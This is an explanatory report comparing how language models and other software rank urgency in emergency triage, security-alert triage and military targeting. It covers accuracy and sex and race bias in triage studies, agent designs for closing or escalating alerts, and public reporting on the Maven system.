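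The sample contained equal numbers of every combination of levels, including easy ones such as level 1 against level 5. Accuracy was 83% when combinations were weighted by how often they occur in practice, and 75% for level 2 against level 3. The latter is a common comparison, since 87% of patients in the Boston emergency records used in *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) are at one of those two levels. GPT-4 also read notes that doctors had written after triage, so it may have had information that the nurses lacked.

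Later studies ask models for the level itself and usually report quadratic-weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of patients to whom the model gives level $i$ and the nurse gives level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one level, but under-triage and over-triage count the same.

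Kappa also depends on the mix of patients. If a model agrees with the nurse on 80% of patients at each of two neighbouring triage levels, kappa is 0.60 when half the patients are at each level, but 0.35 when 90% are at the less urgent level. This makes figures from different hospitals hard to compare.

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, June 2026) tested models on 16,107 real visits, covering every adult who walked into a German emergency department over five months. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The highest value came from a prompt that led the model through the triage rules step by step, the only set-up to reach what the team calls substantial agreement. The models' stated confidence was too high, with an expected calibration error of 0.099 to 0.355. In 23% of cases, repeated runs gave substantially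 different answers. Agreement was lowest on whether a patient belonged in the emergency department or could go to an urgent care practice, with no model's kappa above 0.30.

Step-by-step prompts don't always help. Young and Matthews found that they lowered agreement for all five of their models. With these prompts, 93% of Gemini-3-Flash's answers were recorded as level 1, a share so high that the software may have been misreading the output.

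A larger Greek study found lower agreement than the best German result. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' triage levels with physicians' for 39,375 patients. DeepSeek v3.1 and Gemini 2.5 had the highest kappas, at about 0.47. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.40 in the main results, though the abstract gives 0.47, and GPT-5 scored 0.26 with reasoning and 0.18 without. All seven over-triaged on average. The same prompt also asked which patients needed admission, and on that question GPT-5 with reasoning erred in the other direction, missing more admissions than it wrongly predicted.

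AcuityBench tests stronger models, but on forum posts, chats and written cases instead of emergency records. The table covers the 527 cases with one clear answer, about half of which are emergencies. Each model either chose an urgency level directly or replied to the patient in ordinary conversation, in which case a second model judged how urgent the reply sounded.

| Model | Correct, choosing a level | Under-triaged | Correct, in conversation | Under-triaged |
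|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 35.7% |

When the forced choice and the conversation gave different levels of urgency, the conversation was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, a typical reply began by suggesting a call to the doctor and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down. The judging model agreed with human readers about as often as the readers agreed with each other, roughly three times in four. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but every model shifted in the same direction. Good results on a forced choice don't show that a chatbot will convey the same urgency to a patient.

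Studies of newer models have been small. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 written cases.

### When sex and age are evidence

A counterfactual test for demographic bias changes a patient's sex, race or age and keeps the symptoms the same. Sex and age can be evidence about what is wrong, so a changed answer isn't automatically an error. It is hard to judge whether the changes are errors in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026). In June 2026, Wong gave three low-cost commercial models the same complaint 30 times for each patient description. The complaint was two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and seeing spots, which can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull. The table gives the share of runs in which the model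 sent the patient to an emergency room.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Man or woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to the diagnosis. For young women, the models tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure in the skull without a tumour or other visible cause. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Claude named IIH for 25-year-olds of both sexes, but for men it also listed a possible mass, such as a tumour, in 96.7% of runs. According to Wong, the models then rated the women's cases as less urgent because doctors usually manage IIH outside the emergency room.

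Naming IIH more often for young women is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that they can wait longer. Urgency depends on every possible diagnosis $d$ and on the harm $h(d)$ that waiting would do:

$$U = \sum_d P(d \mid \text{symptoms, sex, age}) \times h(d)$$

Sex can rightly change the probabilities, but a patient's rank should change only if $U$ does. Suppose these symptoms have three possible causes in 25-year-olds, with the following invented frequencies:

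| Cause | Men per million | Women per million | Chance for a man with the symptoms | Chance for a woman with the symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 10 | 10 | 20% | 12% |
| IIH | 5 | 40 | 10% | 47% |
| Something harmless | 35 | 35 | 70% | 41% |

The woman is less likely to have a tumour, because IIH is a more likely explanation for her symptoms. But her chance of having either dangerous condition is 59%, compared with 30% for the man. With these numbers, he is the more urgent patient only if waiting harms a patient with IIH less than about a fifth as much as it harms a patient with a tumour.

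Wong argues that IIH can permanently damage sight and that these symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. If so, the models made an error. But no clinician judged which referral rate was right. Many of the appointments recommended to women were also described as urgent, so the difference in care may be smaller than it appears in the table.

The models' answers are another reason to suspect an error. Their severity ratings were similar for all patients, between 7 and 9 out of 10, so sorting patients by severity would have hidden most of the gap in referrals. Claude also diagnosed IIH in 87% of the runs for 38-year-old women and sent every one of them to the emergency room. If IIH made an appointment sufficient at 25, it is hard to see why it didn't at 38.

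The same result weakens Wong's explanation by showing that a diagnosis of IIH doesn't always lower urgency. Gemini mentioned a possible mass for 87% of the younger women and never sent any of them to the emergency room. Asking for the urgency without a diagnosis would test the explanation directly, but Wong always asked for both. The experiment also used a single set of symptoms, and 30 runs of one case can't show how a model treats women in general, only how consistently it answers that case.

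### Swapping sex in 9,346 records

Young and Matthews cover many more cases. They built short descriptions from Boston emergency records and made a second version of each with the opposite sex and a matching first name. The table gives the share of the 9,346 pairs in which the two versions received different levels. The middle columns split that share by direction, using values calculated from the paper's ratios.

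| Model | Different levels | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Different levels with name, sex and age removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews treat any flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, but they repeated identical inputs only with Gemini. The last column suggests that this threshold is too low for some models. Without the name, sex and age, the two versions of a record should be identical, so the remaining flips are probably noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, these flips are about as common as those in the original test, or more common.

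The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias. Noise should affect men and women equally, but DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man, and this imbalance disappeared when the identifying details were removed. A slight bias toward lower urgency for women could change the direction of the noisy flips without adding many new ones. Gemini showed a weaker imbalance in the same direction, and GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral showed no clear imbalance.

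DeepSeek's imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Men have more heart attacks than women of the same age, so part of this shift could be justified. But urgency also depends on how dangerous a missed case would be. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of that age, which suggests that missing one in a young woman is especially dangerous. Gemini's overall imbalance also grew with age, whereas men's excess risk of heart attack shrinks with age. Heart disease rates don't easily explain that pattern, although the age figures cover all complaints, not just chest pain.

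The shares of women and men whom DeepSeek put at level 1 or 2 differed by 2.4 percentage points, within the paper's limit of five, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem.

Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's imbalance but raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Removing the name, sex and age worked better against directional bias but lowered accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.535 to 0.446, perhaps because age matters in judging how ill someone is.

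### Changing the race label

Two studies from October 2026 tested the effect of race, both using only open models. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) changed the race label in 120 real emergency cases and gave each version to a group of five copies of one model. The copies answered separately, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading some or all of the others' answers, and a final step merged the results. The study tested five models with four arrangements for sharing answers. In all 20 combinations, the Black version of the patient received a more urgent triage level on average than the White version.

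The gaps ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. If every change is a single level, a gap of 0.05 means that among 100 patients, the cases where the Black version is rated more urgent outnumber those where the White version is by five. The models were about equally accurate for both versions. Wang and colleagues argue that the shift is still harmful because a patient's place in the queue then depends on a label and not on medical need.

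The evidence is weak for the paper's claim that every model has at least one arrangement that amplifies the gap. The arrangement cannot matter before the copies communicate, yet Mistral's gap at that stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements. Chance alone can therefore produce differences as large as most of those the paper attributes to teamwork. The evidence that teamwork fails to remove the gap is much stronger. In 57 of the 60 runs, the final decisions favoured the Black version, and in the other three they favoured neither version.

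Removing race words before the final step, or adding an instruction to be fair at that step, changed the gap by only about 0.02 at most, because the earlier answers already contained it. Telling every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. In a rerun with written reasons, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

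The simplest effective remedy was to remove the race label before the first step. Another was to run every version of the patient and average the decisions. Both eliminate the gap by design, and neither made the triage levels noticeably less accurate. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy of the model a different version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others, this cut the gap between the copies by 67% to 94%. Removing the label is less useful when other details in the record reveal the patient's race.

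Aljohani and colleagues added one line of background at a time to 352 children's emergency records and told ten models to ignore such information. They excluded one model because its answers were unstable. A line about race or language changed the triage level in 53% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 72% for one version of MedGemma-27B, so neither size nor medical training prevented these changes. The most stable model was a Qwen2.5-7B that the team had trained for triage. Its triage level changed in 5% of cases, compared with 19% before that training.

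These figures partly reflect the effect of adding any line at all, because the comparison record had none. For the untrained Qwen model, adding "White" changed 16% of the levels and adding "Black" changed 19%. Comparing opposite descriptions is more informative. Adding "English" lowered the urgency rating for 14% of children and raised it for 5%, while needing an interpreter lowered it for 9% and raised it for 17%. Some extra caution may be right when an interpreter is needed, since the nurse may get a less complete history. A stable home lowered the rating for 18% and raised it for under 1%, while homelessness raised it for 16%. Aljohani and colleagues count housing as irrelevant unless it affects the child's condition, but accept that arrival by ambulance or a recent hospital stay can matter.

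The effect of race varies between experiments, and Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harmful shift. None of the tests of sex or race described here used a 2026 flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Human triage and tools already in use

Human triage is also unequal. In the analysis of five million visits that Zhang cites, Black men were 41% more likely to be under-triaged than White women. Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, used language models to measure nurses' bias. They trained four models on real emergency data to imitate the nurses, then swapped the patient's sex in the notes. Women received lower severity ratings than men with the same condition. The difference was greater when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and smaller when the nurse had more experience. This method works only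 if the models learned the bias from the nurses' decisions and did not already have it.

Young and Matthews cite a similar analysis of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, in which the same case received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. In their own test, DeepSeek's net difference was 4.4 percentage points, but the hospitals and methods differ too much to conclude that the model is more biased than nurses. A hospital would need to compare the model with its own staff on the same patients.

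The strongest field evidence comes from a tool that is not a large language model, as JikGuard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* confirms. Taylor and colleagues studied decision-support software that gives the triage nurse a recommendation but leaves the decision to the nurse. iatroX, a medical information site, reports that the study covered 174,648 visits at three hospital sites. With the tool, nurses identified 83.1% of the patients who needed critical care, up from 78.8% before. The median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. These are associations, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed.

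Commercial ties are another reason for caution. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the economics of the same tool, TriageGO. Taylor is one of its eight authors, and three of the others work for Danaher Diagnostics.

Mount Sinai tested another machine-learning model on nearly 50,000 patients at seven New York hospitals. The model, trained on more than a million earlier visits, predicted which patients would need admission. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that adding predictions from more than 500 nurses did not significantly improve the model's accuracy. Predicting admission is different from deciding who should see a doctor first, so the result doesn't show that nurses add nothing to triage.

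There seems to be no comparable field study of a language model in emergency triage. The accuracy and bias figures for language models come from old records and written cases, where assigning the wrong level doesn't delay anyone's treatment. These tests also leave out much of the information a nurse uses. Young and Matthews note that their descriptions omit the patient's general appearance, effort of breathing and ability to walk, and that nurses rely on such impressions when choosing between levels 2 and 3.

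## Security alerts: the cost of closing a real attack

A *security operations center* (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Detection software raises an alert when activity matches one of its rules, and junior analysts either close the alert or escalate it to more experienced colleagues. This amounts to a ranking with two levels and a cut-off between them. A closed alert usually gets no second look, whereas patients with a low triage level stay in the waiting room, where staff can notice if they get worse. Developers are now testing language models for deciding which alerts to close or escalate.

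### Why most alerts are harmless

Few security alerts come from successful attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analyzed 115.6 million network alerts from the security operations center (SOC) of a US supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The SOC's nine staff received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were *benign triggers*, in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the organization keeps for an old system.

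Many rules are broad by design. A rule that matches one exact file name misses an attacker who renames the file, while a rule that matches any unknown program also flags ordinary new software. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increase analysts' workload, so rule writers have to balance coverage against false alarms.

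Escalating a harmless alert takes some of an analyst's time, while closing a real one can leave an attacker free inside the network. But escalating everything is also risky, because analysts who face too many false alarms start to miss real attacks. Yang and colleagues note that security software raised alerts before the data breach at the US retailer Target, but the security operations center (SOC) did not act on them.

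### Ten thousand alerts, twenty of them real

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day and 20 of them are real. The table compares three systems.

| System | Real alerts closed | Harmless alerts escalated | Accuracy | Closed alerts that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.80% |
| Catches 60% of real alerts, escalates 1% of harmless ones | 8 | 100 | 98.9% | 99.92% |
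| Catches 95% of real alerts, escalates 5% of harmless ones | 1 | 499 | 95.0% | 99.99% |

The system that misses every attack has the highest accuracy. The systems are in the right order in the last column, but they differ so little that a vendor of any of the three could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of closed alerts are harmless. Only the miss rates (100%, 40% and 5%) clearly separate them.

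The third system has a low miss rate, but it escalates 518 alerts, of which about one in 27 is real. At 15 minutes each, they take about 130 hours to check, compared with 28 hours for the second system's 112. Whether catching seven more real alerts justifies about 100 more hours of work depends on how much damage the attacks could do.

### Five ways to investigate an alert

ALERT-BENCH, published in October 2026, tests whether a model can make these decisions when it has to find the evidence itself. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of logs from a simulated company network, including a staged attack, through a widely used open-source detection system. They sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The model received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding alerts and logs before closing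 or escalating the alert.

The model was always OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, but the team organized its investigation in five ways:

- *Direct-Prompt*: the model makes up to three searches and decides.
- *ReAct*: the model makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next.
- *Self-Consistency*: the model runs three ReAct investigations, and the majority decision wins.
- *Self-Refine*: the model investigates, then criticizes and revises its own decision.
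- *Chain-of-Verification*: the model investigates, writes questions to check its decision, answers them and revises.

The miss rate ranged from 40.4% with Direct-Prompt to 70.2% with Chain-of-Verification. More computation did not lower the miss rate: Direct-Prompt used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert, and Chain-of-Verification used the most, about 33,000.

The five methods often missed different attack alerts. All five missed 26 of the 225, and all five caught only 32. Escalating every alert that at least one method escalated would have caught 199 (88%), but would also have raised 143 false alarms. The model could therefore recognise most of the missed alerts, and whether it did depended on how the investigation went.

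### Why the model closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues read the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring failures. The most damaging was treating an empty search as evidence of safety. With ReAct, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. With Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. About a third of the missed attack alerts (211 of 602) came from investigations that found nothing.

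The more likely a search is to find evidence of a real attack, the more an empty result should reassure the model. Suppose an alert has a 20% chance of being an attack. If a well-chosen search comes back empty in 10% of attacks and 90% of harmless cases, an empty result divides the odds by nine and lowers the chance to about 3%. If the search covers the wrong hour, it comes back empty whether or not there was an attack, and the chance is still 20%.

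In a second test by the same team, the model made such a search when an attacker's scanner was trying one web address after another. The model searched for the web address in the alert, which the scanner had tried only once, so it found only that alert and closed it. Searching for the scanner's own network address would probably have revealed the rest of the scan.

The second failure came when the model reviewed its own decisions. With Self-Refine, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. With Chain-of-Verification, it corrected 25 and turned 132 right ones into errors. Self-Refine raised false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted the information it already had.

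Part of this imbalance arises because most decisions were already right. Only about one in ten was wrong before the review (calculated from the paper's figures), so reversing decisions at random would also have introduced far more errors than it corrected. About one in six of the actual reversals corrected an error, so the reviews were slightly better than chance at finding errors, but not nearly good enough to justify changing the decisions.

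The third failure was that the model did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though nobody may check a closed alert again. Depending on the method, it made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before closing as before escalating. With four of the five methods, fewer of the searches before closing returned any records. This is partly reasonable because 433 of the harmless alerts were successful logins to a mail server, which need little checking. But none of the methods required stronger evidence before closing an alert that looked suspicious.

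### A separate investigator, challenger and judge

The team designed a system called AIDA to correct these failures by dividing the work among three roles, all played by the same model. The investigator makes up to five searches and commits to a decision, citing the evidence. The challenger sees the decision and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The judge then decides or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in total. The judge can close an alert only if there is a positive reason to think it harmless or the search was sufficiently complete.

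In one case, the investigator saw seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes and called them an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The challenger pointed out that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. The other methods escalated 8.5% to 14.0%, but a perfect system would have escalated 18.0%, the share of attack alerts in the sample. Only 12 of AIDA's escalations were false alarms. At the same error rates, 10,000 alerts with only 20 attack alerts among them would produce about 117 false alarms and 19 correct escalations. AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert, or $2,600 to $14,600 a day at the volumes that Yang and colleagues observed.

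The division into roles does not seem to have caused the drop in misses. Tsegai and colleagues removed roles one at a time in a test on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from the attack. The counts below were calculated from their published rates.

| Roles | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
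| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone missed no more attack alerts than the full system, at less than a fifth of the cost. The other roles mainly reduced false alarms. On the full sample, the judge reversed the investigator's decision 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the investigator had marked for escalation. It therefore never corrected a decision to close an attack alert. It also never requested a second round.

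The investigator's instructions may explain most of the improvement. They describe closing an alert as the riskier decision, tell the model to try other searches when one returns little, and warn that an alert about scanning may be the only evidence of the scan. The paper includes these instructions but not those for the five other methods, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in prompts. The team also tuned AIDA on 170 other alerts from the same four days.

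The miss rate also depends on the underlying model. On the same 300 alerts, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's miss rate of 7%, but the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39%. Gemma 4 31B missed none, though more than a third of its escalations were false alarms.

### Two rules that beat the benchmark

The sample is much easier to sort than these results suggest. The paper's table of alerts by detection rule, slightly condensed here, shows why.

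| What the rule detected | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error (failed request) | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| General intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| All other rules | 2 | 41 |

The first two rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a filter that escalated only the alerts from those rules would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. This result is calculated from the table; the paper does not report it. Without using a language model, the filter would outperform AIDA, which caught 218 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms.

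Choosing the two rules after seeing the answers gives them an unfair advantage over AIDA, and many failed requests on a busy public website are harmless. But simple methods that don't use the answers also work here. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of alerts from the same simulated attack and detection system. Ranking the alerts by the severity level built into each rule gave an AUC of 0.99. Ranking them by how many alerts the same computer raised at about the same time gave 1.00, a perfect order.

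Simple methods don't always work this well. Across the eight sets of alerts that Uetz and colleagues tested, ranking by severity gave an average AUC of only 0.72. In one set, counting alerts within an hour gave an AUC of 0.00, so it ranked every harmless alert above every real one. The ALERT-BENCH sample is therefore unusually easy, and a language model could still be useful on harder ones.

AIDA's 3.1% miss rate on ALERT-BENCH shows that it can recognise scans for weak points, which produced 223 of the 225 attack alerts. The other two came from the attacker gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed one of them. Two alerts are too few to estimate how often AIDA would miss an intruder who is already inside.

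The high miss rates of the other five methods are still a bad sign, because the model failed where a two-rule filter would succeed. But they may partly reflect a different standard for which alerts deserve attention. Closing an alert about one failed web request is defensible, and Yang and colleagues categorize failed attempts separately from true attacks. An analyst also needs to see only one of the 126 alerts from a single type of scan to notice it, so missing 40% of them does not mean missing 40% of attacks. The statistical tests overstate how certain the comparisons are, because they treat alerts as independent when many came from the same few scans.

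The second test used another, more varied simulated attack, which included password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 came from the attack. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts is a small sample, and the paper does not report how the other five methods or a simple filter would have done.

### Newer models, with and without limits

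Stronger models do well when they are given the relevant evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), each alert came with the relevant recording of network traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 54 of 55 real attacks and cleared 73 of 80 harmless alerts. With that error rate on harmless alerts, almost 9%, it would still raise about 870 false alarms in the example with 10,000 alerts.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested two Gemini models in a simulation of a large technology company. The study counted closed alerts separately from lost attacks, those for which no alert reached an analyst. Gemini 4 lost 12 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had found, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 17. Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, so judging them by workload alone would have hidden the losses.

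Canale then sent alerts with a high risk score straight to analysts and let the model close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The detection software also combined related signals better. In three simulated periods, it found 127 attacks, of which 102 would reach analysts whatever the model decided. None of the other 25 was lost with Gemini 4, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, four attacks were lost.

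The confidence limit works only if the model's stated confidence varies with the evidence. A small model that Canale had trained for the task output a confidence of 0.9 for every alert, so the limit never stopped it, and it missed 15 of the 25 attacks. The fixed route for high-risk alerts does not depend on the model's judgment, which is valuable because attackers can write some of the text being ranked, such as file names and command lines.

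None of the studies in this section tested a GPT-6 model or a Claude model newer than Sonnet 4.5.

### Who decides what deserves escalation

ALERT-BENCH counts every alert from the staged attack as worth escalating, but real organizations set their own standards. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) builds such standards into the triage system. Several agents running on GPT-5-mini identify the type of alert, gather evidence and apply a written rule for that type. Under one rule, malicious commands require action only if the user is an administrator. An organization worried about attackers who start from an ordinary employee's account would want action on malicious commands from those accounts too.

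On investigations recorded in companies' security operations centers, CORTEX achieved an F1 of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent using the same tools. The paper gives no miss rate. It reports that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but defines this as the share of "non-actionable" predictions that were wrong. Read literally, this means that about one in seven alerts CORTEX closed would have needed action, but the definition is too unclear to tell whether the paper measured this.

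*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) instead derives the standard from past decisions by analysts at one large company. A model writes a triage guide from 100 earlier alerts and revises it repeatedly. The software accepts a final version only if that version misses none of the real threats among those 100 alerts. It then tries to close as many harmless alerts as possible. If no version passes, people continue to handle all the alerts.

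The team tested the guides on 150 later alerts from each of four types, using the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. The table compares the model's results without and with its guide. The last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall.

| Type of alert | Real threats | Threats caught | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email | 66 | 98% → 100% | 11% → 34% |
| Suspicious program activity | 60 | 77% → 81% | 68% → 76% |
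| Access to stored credentials | 19 | 83% → 100% | 51% → 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% → 100% | 88% → 98% |

A guide that missed no threats in the earlier alerts missed about one in five later threats from suspicious programs. For stored credentials, the guide caught every threat but closed fewer than half of the harmless alerts, because most of those came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier period. Catching five out of five threats is also weak evidence of a low miss rate.

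REFINE and CORTEX can't be ranked against each other because they used different alerts and standards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently and that the right label can change over time. For instance, a malicious address that deserved escalation last month may be safe to ignore once the company's firewall blocks it.

"Threats caught" in the table therefore measures agreement with that company's analysts. If the analysts had been closing one kind of real attack by mistake, REFINE would learn to close it too and could still score 100%. Chen and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the alerts the system closes, but this would reveal the mistake only if the reviewers applied a different standard than the analysts did.

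## Military targeting: what is publicly known

Outsiders often can't find out which military targets software has ranked, how it ranked them, or whom a strike killed. A company, by contrast, can have analysts recheck a sample of its closed security alerts. The most feared error in targeting is ranking something too high, since it may be a school, whereas the main danger in a clinic is ranking an urgent patient too low. Low ranks matter in targeting too, because a missile launcher near the bottom of the list may fire before anyone strikes it.

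### Detecting, nominating, ordering and approving

"AI targeting" can refer to any of four steps:

- *Detection*: finding objects, such as vehicles, in images or other data.
- *Nomination*: proposing an object, building or person as a target.
- *Ordering*: ranking the nominated targets.
- *Approval*: deciding to strike.

Most of the public information concerns the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017. The system displays intelligence from many sources on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the think tank CSIS. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.

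Computer-vision models detect possible targets in drone or satellite images and draw a yellow box around them, and people check the label. Language models reportedly help with the next stage. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action.

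A correct detection can still lead to a mistaken strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two farm workers and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home. The US military rejected his claim. The vehicle was real, so if the men were civilians, the error came after detection.

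Public reports disagree on whether language models nominate targets. In March 2026 the Washington Post, as quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, cited two unnamed people who said that Maven, powered by Anthropic's Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites Shashank Joshi of The Economist as saying that Claude coordinates Maven's other modules but does not recommend targets itself.

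Defense One reports that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. None of the reports describes a language model approving a strike. However, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the military is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether strikes in Iran are legal. Military lawyers normally advise commanders on that question.

### Does Maven rank targets?

CSIS describes a Maven algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft and other assets for a given strike. Public demonstrations show users comparing these options by distance, fuel and time to strike. The ranking starts only after someone has chosen the target.

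The evidence that Maven also ranks targets is weaker. The Post's two sources said that it "prioritized those targets according to importance". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, but names no source for this. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the Post for the claim that the military used Claude to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but in the quoted passage the Post's sources spoke only of hundreds of targets, suggested during planning.

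Maven therefore probably ranks targets, but nobody has published how. The order could come from a language model's judgment, a formula, or priorities that officers entered by hand. The accounts in the Post and Defense One may both be true if other modules supply the targets and Claude writes the list that the user sees. In that case, Claude could still affect the order, because models that write out a ranking sometimes omit items or copy the input order.

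It is also unclear which language model Maven uses now. The Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. CSIS could not establish which company's models, if any, would replace it. Kane and Chaudhry report that the number of AI companies with access to the Pentagon's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight in May 2026. They add that the Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt leading new models within 30 days of release, so a test of the ranking could soon be out of date.

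### More users and faster strikes

Maven had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO's version became fully operational in June. Not every user chooses targets, since Maven also has tools for analysing documents and sharing intelligence with allies.

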